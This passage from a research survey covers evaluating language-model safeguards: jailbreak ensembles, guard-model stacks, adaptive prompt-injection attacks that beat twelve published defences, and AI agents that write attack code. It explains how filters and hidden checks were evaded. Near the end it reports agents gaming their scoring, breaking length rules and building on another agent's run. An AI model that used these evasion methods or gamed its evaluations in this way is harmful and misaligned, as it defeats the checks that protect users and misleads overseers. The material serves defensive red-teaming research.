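LAA was the strongest attack on the undefended models, but Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that detects jailbreaks, stopped it completely. Chu and colleagues think this is because prompts built from a fixed starting text all look alike. A random search with a different starting text might have evaded the classifier. The success rates are high partly because the questions include mild policy violations, and the models answered 42% of them without any jailbreak.

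In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) made the test harder by letting each attack search against the safeguard itself. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, with a *guard model*, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. An evolutionary search that recombined sentences from a fixed pool succeeded in 74% of attempts without the guard model and 3% with it, so a tester who ran only this attack would have judged the guard model excellent.

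Their other attack used a language model to rewrite its own prompts. It succeeded in 19% of attempts against the guard model, after trying a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the evolutionary search. The guard model recognised the recombined sentences as a jailbreak, but the rewriting model turned the request itself into something that looked harmless. Without the guard model, this attack had succeeded in only 22% of attempts, so the guard model barely reduced its success. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard model, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already found without one.)

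On the unprotected model, adding the rewriting attack raised the share of attempts in which either attack worked from 74% to 76%, so it looked almost redundant. With the guard model in place, it raised that share from 3% to 21%. Testers who choose their attacks on an undefended model could easily discard the one that works best against the guarded one.

### Whether safeguards fail together

Companies often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that gets past both is:

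p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. Suppose each safeguard lets through 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, 4% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and with a correlation of 1, 20% do, so the second safeguard stops no additional attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people apply this reasoning to three different quantities, and they measured each on a stack of seven safeguards.

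*Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* measures whether the same behaviours get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each. Leaving out pairs with the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this association arose because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and allowing for the differences in difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness beyond these differences.

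*Prompt-level co-failure* measures whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula requires. On 800 adversarial prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Another two blocked 7 and 30 prompts. Running the unprotected model on the same prompts identifies such safeguards, because their results match its own.

The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the separate tests predicted a residual of 47%, but an attack on the full stack succeeded 57% of the time. The seven safeguards together also falsely refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the separate tests had indicated that at least one of them would refuse 60%.

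These results come from single-message attacks on small, older models. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the attack succeeded too rarely for a useful behaviour-level comparison. The gap between the separate tests and the full stack appeared on both models, so a tester should run each attack against the full stack.

### The search for an equivalent of AutoAttack

HarmBench standardised the behaviours, the judge and the test procedure. JailbreakBench, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes, also keeps a public collection of prompts that have worked. Rerunning those prompts tests a new defence against a static set of attacks, which developers can train their models to refuse. Neither benchmark specifies which attacks are sufficient.

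*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* concludes that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack and lists six requirements for one:

- **Efficiency:** the total cost is low, including any training, the target's answers and the judging.
- **Access:** the attack needs little knowledge of the target and, ideally, only its outputs.
- **Transferability:** it works on models and requests that it did not train on.
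- **Harmfulness:** it gets seriously harmful answers, and more computation makes it stronger.
- **Applicability:** it takes little manual work or engineering, and few queries to the target.
- **Adaptability:** it uses the target's responses to adjust itself to the defence.

The last requirement is weaker than requiring an adaptive attack in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because nobody has to study the defence. The IHO researchers call an attack that meets it "adapting" and argue that hand-designed attacks take too much work to serve as a standard. They do not require attacks that fail in different places, as AutoAttack's do.

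Their own candidate is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). An attacking model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats six times. IHO needs only the target's answers, so it can attack a system with filters around the model.

They compared IHO with other attacks at 512 target answers per behaviour, counting only answers that StrongREJECT scored above 0.8. Results for five of the eight targets, on the 60 behaviours used in training, were:

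| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N (sampling) | Jailbreak-R1 (reinforcement learning) | Inpainting (IHO before training) | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 83% | 50% | 92% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 33% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers plus a detector | – | 7% | 3% | 7% | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 55% |

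Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training both change the model itself to make it harder to jailbreak. Best-of-N tied for first place on plain Llama 3 but never succeeded against latent adversarial training. IHO scored highest on all eight targets when tested on 40 behaviours it had not trained on.

The budgets were less equal than they look. PAIR uses the target's replies to improve its prompts, but in this comparison it had 512 starting points and only one step, so it could not make any improvements. The budget of 512 answers also seems to exclude IHO's training, which at the listed settings uses 15,360 prompts in each of six cycles, or about 1,500 extra answers from the target for each training behaviour. This extra training is reasonable if many testers reuse the attacking model, but a new defence may need new training, since IHO models trained on weakly protected targets did poorly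 against robust ones.

The judge is a bigger concern, because StrongREJECT was used both to train IHO and to score it. The advantage sometimes shrank when the HarmBench classifier was used as a second judge. On the new behaviours, training raised success against Circuit Breakers from 25% to 72% under StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% under the HarmBench classifier. Against latent adversarial training, the gains under the two judges were much closer, at 22 and 20 points.

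One of the researchers also labelled flagged answers without knowing which attack had produced them. The judges overstated success most, by 213%, for Inpainting against Circuit Breakers. Its success rate was 36.7% according to StrongREJECT but 11.7% according to the human labels for all 65 flagged answers. IHO's estimated success also fell after correction for such errors, but it remained well above Inpainting's.

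IHO did well against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per behaviour, the success rate, as judged with StrongREJECT, was 85.0% for an attacking model trained on GLM and 92.5% for one trained on Qwen, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. The researchers also planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for such work. In addition to a good attack, a standard test for commercial models would need the companies' permission.

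### Whether one strong attack can replace an ensemble

Testing with IHO alone would not be enough, because it misses behaviours that another attack can break. The IHO comparison does not show which behaviours each attack broke, but on Qwen 2.5 7B, Jailbreak-R1 broke about 55 of the 60 and IHO about 52, so Jailbreak-R1 must have broken at least three that IHO missed. IHO also writes only 32 tokens per attack, so it is unlikely to find a weakness that appears only in very long inputs or over several turns of conversation.

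Even different settings of one attack can succeed on different behaviours. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with nine combinations of strategy and number of rounds. The best combination succeeded on 69% of behaviours, and the nine together succeeded on 88%. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B with 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target a code and sends the request in it. The best setting succeeded on 17% of behaviours, and all 36 together succeeded on 43%.

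Some of that gain may come from having more tries. Maple and colleagues do not compare the 36 settings with running the best setting 36 times.

Ensembles of attacks seem to matter more once a system has defences. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports results for eleven attacks on models that read both images and text. With only a guard model in place, the best single attack broke between 53% and 73% of the behaviours that the full ensemble broke. The ensemble's success rate was 3.3 times the average of the eleven attacks' rates without defences, and up to 6.8 times the average with the strongest defence.

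A collection of weak jailbreaks can be more dangerous than its average success rate suggests, because an attacker can learn which ones work on a target instead of trying every one on every request. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested algorithms that learn this from experience. Using only the ten weakest jailbreaks in a large collection, the algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

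A trained attack such as IHO is a sensible first choice for a test because it comes close to the best result on every target tried. The evidence does not support using it alone, especially on an unfamiliar defence. The strongest attacks in the literature, which broke twelve defences in 2025, also came from several families, including attacks by people.

### Picking the attacks and reporting the worst case

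Luo and Han give an example of how to choose attacks. They sorted 19 attacks into five groups, gave every attack in a group the same number of queries, and kept the most effective on six undefended models. As a control, they sent the plain request the same number of times. They dropped the group of prompts that assign the model a fixed persona, because it did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. From the group that used gradients on other models, they kept two attacks with very different results. DSN succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama 2 and 30% with Llama 3, while Adaptive succeeded on 2% and 100%.

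Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks on undefended models may miss some that suit particular defences, and their selection probably did. They left out TAP because another rewriting attack had a higher average, but TAP kept most of its success under Prompt-Guard when Chu and colleagues tested it. Luo and Han kept Adaptive, which appears to be the same attack as LAA, and Prompt-Guard stopped LAA completely.

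A tester can keep the useful parts of this method and choose on the defended system instead:

1. Fix the behaviours, the judge, the answer length and the attacker's permitted access. Set some behaviours aside for choosing attacks, as HarmBench does with 100 of its 510.
2. Group the available attacks by how they search and what their prompts look like, then take one or two from each group. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) uses a similar rule, requiring at least three methods that cover different layers of defence.
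3. Run these attacks on the complete system with equal budgets. Include plain repeated requests, and run each attack twice with different random seeds.
4. Start the final set with the attack that breaks the most behaviours, then keep adding the one that breaks the most of those remaining. AutoAE builds its sets for image classifiers in much the same way. Stop when a new attack adds no more than a second run of one already in the set.
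5. Run the final set on the other behaviours, letting each attack search against the complete system. Have people check the flagged answers, particularly where a behaviour counts as broken because of a single answer.

The main result should be the worst case, where a behaviour counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, as with images in AutoAttack. The share of broken behaviours rises with the number of attacks and tries, so two defences are comparable only if they were tested against the same set of attacks with the same budget.

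The report should also give each attack's own success rate and the number of behaviours for which only that attack succeeded. For the guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, 55 of the 64 successful attempts came from the rewriting attack, so a developer would know to work on harmless-looking requests first.

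## Testing language-model defences with adaptive attackers

Even a well-chosen set of jailbreaks contains only attacks written for other targets. Researchers had been adapting their attacks to image defences since 2017, but most designers of language-model defences went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks.

### Two earlier studies

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) adjusted their attack to each model but not to each request. They combined a hand-written prompt with a random search like the one in Square Attack, keeping changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attack succeeded on all 50 harmful requests for nearly every model they tried, including models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

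Much of that success came from the adjustments. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped. A prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 100%. R2D2, a model trained to resist the gradient attack GCG, complied with only 12% of requests until Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt, which raised the figure to 90% even without a search. Anthropic did not provide the token probabilities that the search needs, but its interface let users write the start of the model's answer, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

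No single method worked well on every model, so they warned that even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overstate robustness. Their own figures depend on GPT-4 as the judge, which wrongly counted several failed attacks on Claude 2.1 as successes. Even answers that received GPT-4's top score were not always useful to an attacker.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection on *agents*, language models that can use tools such as email or payments. Every defence failed more than half the time against an attack adapted to it. On an agent built on Vicuna-7B, for example, training the model against such attacks cut the success rate of the original injections from 56% to 12%, but the adapted attack succeeded more than 50% of the time.

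One of the eight defences was a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text. Strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent, while strings optimised to get past it succeeded 76% of the time. Zhan and colleagues also tried each attack on the other defences, and it usually worked best on the defence it was built for.

Their attacker had full access to two small models, and most of the defences were simple, such as a warning in the prompt. They tested 100 cases and never combined defences. They did not establish whether more elaborate defences would also fail, or whether an attacker would need access to the model's internals.

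### The attack loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, answered both questions with attacks on twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. They describe every attack as a loop of four steps:

1. **Propose** one or more candidate inputs.
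2. **Score** them by running them on the defended system.
3. **Select** the most promising ones.
4. **Update** the method for proposing candidates, and repeat.

They ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and with people. They do not consider a defence robust if any of the four beats it.

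Scoring is the hardest step to automate. If the only feedback is whether an attempt worked, repeated failures don't show how to improve the next attempt, and the search becomes random. The evolutionary search therefore uses the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 given by another model. Against one defence, however, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string, without achieving anything useful, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

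"The Attacker Moves Second" defines three levels of access: white-box, black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with only the finished text. In all three cases, it assumes the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They used the evolutionary search and human attackers on the eight defences tested in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with hidden injections. They used reinforcement learning on the other four, and also gave that attack the methods section of each defence's paper. They used gradients on only one defence, because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable.

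### Results for the twelve defences

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The AgentDojo figures in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash marks the four defences tested on other benchmarks.

| Type | Defence | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
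| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
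| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini and the search succeeded 100% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text, therefore changed very little. The fixed attack succeeded only 1% of the time on MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting, but its success rate on that model was already only 5% without it.

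The three training defences were trained on attacks prepared beforehand. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, close to the 5% in the table. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of these three defences to that of image classifiers trained on weak attacks.

The filters are small classifiers that look for suspicious text. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. PIGuard did best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

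Defences based on secret knowledge run a hidden check. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and flags the input if the model fails to do so. The attack redirected the model to a different task while still getting it to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Given a description of how MELON works, the search soon produced such injections deliberately, and its success rate rose to 95%.

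The defences helped more on GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to close this gap, but they did not test that. Their statement that prompting defences add no robustness fits the results on the other models better.

### People and automated search

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know whether a defence was in place. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a defence and a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

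This comparison favours people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas the search was run only once on each scenario, with up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search considerably. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison is good evidence that the search missed real weaknesses, but weaker evidence that a typical expert would beat it.

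### What a single attempt misses

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, measures how much an attacker gains from further attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper fairly. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each round.

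| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same 945 contests and differ only in the cut-off. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. Success was still rising at the last round, so even 15 rounds did not show the models' full vulnerability.

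The attacker's success depended on its memory as well as the number of attempts. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that record won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. A developer who tests a new model with attacks that beat an older one could therefore see few of them succeed even if the new model has just as many weaknesses of its own.

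### Objections to the stronger attacker

One objection is that no real attacker has unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a few days on rented processors would overcome it. Their successful searches also needed few queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, which would hardly discourage a determined attacker.

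The attacker's query budget matters more for some newer models. The strongest defender in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. The 87% figure is relevant to a company that can limit attackers to 150 queries, but the company needs evidence that the limit holds, since an attacker may be able to practise on a private copy of the system.

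Real attackers may be less likely to have the feedback these tests assume than the computing power. Against filters, the search used the filter's confidence score and a record of what the agent did after each injection. Someone who plants text on a web page may see neither. The 76% result against MELON suggests that an attacker can do well without knowing the defence, but that attacker still saw the agent's output.

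**The attack success rates are not comparable across defences.** Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, used different attacks, and say that they did not aim to rank the defences. Their rates of 71% against PIGuard and 100% against Circuit Breakers do not show which defence is better, because the first is for prompt injections and the second is for jailbreaks. This is a good reason not to rank the defences by these results, but it does not affect the finding that each one failed.

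Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still stop casual attackers, and they call detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence. Their figures support this for only some products. Against the fixed attack on Gemini, PIGuard cut the success rate from 30% to 0% and Protect AI cut it to 15%, but both reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 39%. PromptGuard left that share almost unchanged but cut the attack's success rate only to 26%. A company that wants a filter for casual attacks should therefore also measure how well it stops them.

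**Defenders can respond by retraining the model on the attacks that beat it.** He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, using attacks generated by reinforcement learning. The attack success rate fell for the kinds of attack used in training but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for a kind the model had not seen. The attacker had kept reusing a few successful tricks, so the model learned to resist only those.

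Jain and colleagues got better results by adding a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. It dropped to zero in two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, but did not change in one that involved a secret password. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut attack success from 57% to 31%.

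Defenders can also put protection outside the model, in ordinary code that controls which actions an agent may take. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios. Their twelve successes are therefore little evidence about these defences. The researchers add that such defences suit only some tasks.

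Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that designers have tested out-of-band defences mainly with static attacks. They tested one such defence, Progent, with a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written by hand for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence could always use the static attacks instead, so the 2.6% figure suggests that the new attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with out-of-band defences being harder to beat, but doesn't prove it.

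### How defence papers tested themselves in 2026

Several 2026 defence papers include a test that they call adaptive, but the tests differ greatly. *MINE* (2026) reports one attack, which its designers wrote with full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and refines its attacks separately for each defence. Its attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights.

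In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a system in which fixed code decides which actions are allowed. He proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions, provided that the system labels the source of each input correctly. Untrusted text can still influence the wording of an answer, and he has only test results for how often the system resists this influence. It did so in 94% of cases on a held-out test and in 87% under adaptive attack.

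Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested their own defence, which adds safety instructions to each request and has the model review its answer before releasing it. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded 9.7% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45.0% of behaviours. On Llama 3.1 8B, two older defences performed similarly against fixed attacks, which succeeded 7.0% and 8.0% of the time, but the ten-attempt attacker succeeded 31.3% and 16.3% of the time.

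Bayoumi and colleagues also hid the model's replies from the attacker. With their defence in place, the attacker still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled behaviours, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Jain and colleagues found that removing memory had a large effect, but their attacker without memory could not see its own earlier attempts either. Much of the benefit of memory may come from helping the attacker avoid repeating what it has already tried.

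RETA, a defence from He and colleagues, has one of the more thorough evaluations. It trains an agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's task. The training attacks come from a model rewarded for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, which is meant to prevent the narrow learning seen in the retraining experiment.

They tested RETA on two small models with six attacks that revise their injections in response to the agent's behaviour, including an evolutionary search based on the one that Nasr and colleagues used. The test tasks were separate from the training tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against RETA, compared with 32.1% without a defence and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. No attack had a success rate above 10% against RETA on either model. The agent with RETA completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the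 undefended model's 61.9%. Under adaptive attack, however, it completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign.

The 2.92% average understates the risk, because a real attacker could try all six attacks. He and colleagues ran each attack on 40 cases, so the average represents seven successes in 240 runs. The best attack accounted for three of them. Together, the six attacks broke between three and seven of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how much their successes overlap. Sampling error is also large with so few cases, and the best attack's three successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 20%.

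The strength of the attacks is a bigger concern. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them, yet the evolutionary search succeeded on only 57.5% of them without a defence. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every case on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and in 96% of cases on MetaSecAlign. The models differ, and a small model may fail to carry out an injected task because it is less capable. Even so, an attack that misses so many cases on an undefended model probably misses some on a defended one.

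The six attacks respond to RETA's behaviour, but they are general methods that do not specifically target its reasoning step. In some of the failures that He and colleagues examined, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted in its reasoning and then carried it out anyway. An attack written to exploit this weakness would be a much harder test of RETA than any of the six.

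## Using AI agents to write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Since then, researchers have built a program that tries combinations of known techniques on each new defence, and others have had AI agents write and revise the attack code.

### Searching over known parts

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces A³, a tool that searches for an attack suited to each image defence (not to be confused with Adaptive Auto Attack, 2022). The paper divides the components of existing adaptive attacks into three groups: search methods with their settings, loss functions, and changes that make a network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA.

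A³ first runs Auto-PGD on altered copies of the network and keeps the copy whose adversarial examples work best on the real defence. It then tries 64 combinations of search method, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack is left. Finally, it looks for a second and a third attack for the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

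Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defended CIFAR-10 models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence blocked its gradients. On ten models, A³ left accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points lower. On the other 14 the results were about the same, and A³'s attacks typically ran twice as fast. Four of the models show the range:

| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ | A³ with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
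| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.80% | 62.79% | – |
| Adversarial training plus random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | – |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, at 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Rejection of suspicious inputs (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |

A³'s two largest gains over AutoAttack depended partly on extra computation. For k-Winners-Take-All, A³'s better result took 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. On five leading models with adversarial training, the two tools' results differed by at most 0.1 points, and every attack A³ found was a variation on Auto-PGD.

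A³ also compared well with attacks written by experts. The designers of the rejection defence had reduced its accuracy to 31.6% themselves, and A³ reduced it to 26.87%. On one version of k-Winners-Take-All, the hand-made attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Even after Yao and colleagues removed that attack's search method from A³'s parts, A³ reduced accuracy to 2.31% by another method. But all of these defences had weaknesses that known parts could exploit. Yao and colleagues say that the set of parts will always be incomplete and that people still have to invent new kinds of attack.

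### Agents that write the whole attack

An agent built on a language model can read a defence's code and write its own attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well this works. They searched 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 sufficiently different image defences with public code, and managed to run the code for 46 papers. These gave 51 implementations, because some papers had more than one. They added 24 from a self-study course that reimplements published defences in simple, readable code.

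The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered versions within that limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. An agent designed for the task did better by working in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try the one-step attack FGSM, and extend that to PGD. In July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published a later version of the study with a newer model and a combination of several agents:

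| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

These scores are out of date. The project's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and include no 2026 model. Current agents would probably break many more of the real defences, since a lot of the failures were ordinary programming problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

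Other failures were closer to the real difficulty of attacking a defence. One agent replaced an operation that had no gradient with a substitute that returned the sum of the pixel values. Its gradient wasn't zero, but it was useless as a search direction. The agents also did not find a way around defences that masked their gradients, and giving them an earlier paper describing a successful attack made no significant difference.

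### Agents that improve attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the narrower job of rewriting the search algorithm, starting from gradient-guided attacks on language models. These attacks, such as GCG, search for a short string that makes a model produce a chosen text. The agents didn't write prompts or strings themselves.

In the main runs, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which had code and results for more than 30 published methods. It repeatedly studied the results so far, wrote a new version of the algorithm, ran it, and read the score. The score was a loss that falls as the target model becomes more likely to produce the chosen text. Every version had the same computing budget and string length, and the final tests used cases the agent had not seen. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the settings of 25 of the published methods with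 Optuna, a standard tuning program, using 100 trials for each method.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that checks text against a safety policy. The best agent-written algorithm got harmful requests past it 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. The other target was the prompt-injection defence Meta-SecAlign-70B. The agent had developed its algorithms on three unrelated models, where the goal was to make the model output random text. These algorithms made Meta-SecAlign print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned earlier methods.

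In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the best earlier methods had scored only 10% and 56% on these two targets, so the size of the agent's lead depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. Also, only the algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign. The attack still needed that model's gradients to find a string for each case.

Most of the improvement came from recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, though the agent added some new ways to get a stuck search moving again. Two runs, one with Opus 4.6 and one with Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same pair of published methods with different settings.

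The agents did much better with the library of earlier methods. Their best loss on the random-text task was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when they started with only GCG. The best published method scored 3.78 as released and 1.70 after tuning, so agents without the library did worse than ordinary tuning software with access to it. Like A³, these agents were good at finding the right combination of existing techniques.

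The choice of agent made a large difference too. On unseen random targets, the losses were 0.24 for Kimi K2.6, 0.26 for Opus 4.6, 2.10 for GPT-5.5 and 3.64 for GLM-5.1, against 2.45 for the best tuned method. But Opus's leading algorithm did worse than a tuned version of plain GCG on Llama 2 7B, which the agent had used during development, with a loss of 4.49 against 3.05.

### Gaming the score

After about 95 versions against the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the string longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the previous run's best string. The training loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but these changes did not help on the unseen requests.

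Testing on unseen cases doesn't always reveal the problem. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 lowered the loss by including the target text in the search's starting string. This worked just as well on new random targets, where its loss of 0.04 was the lowest of any agent. The new version did worse than the tuned baseline only on the prompt-injection task. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude run on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped GPT-5.5's run and rolled it back to an earlier point.

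Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a check against this into their system, which attacks coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Before writing each attack, the system records why it should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. After every ten attempts, a separate auditor agent looks for gaming, weak explanations and gaps in coverage. Removing the auditor barely changed success during the search, which fell from 74.00% to 72.46%, but reduced success on new cases by 17.78 points.

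### Working without the model's internals

The Claudini algorithms need gradients, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed commercial model. Other agents need only the model's outputs. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits the program that generates jailbreaks, then reads three judges' verdicts and reasons. This goes further than a trained attacker such as IHO, which learns to write better prompts but keeps the same training procedure.

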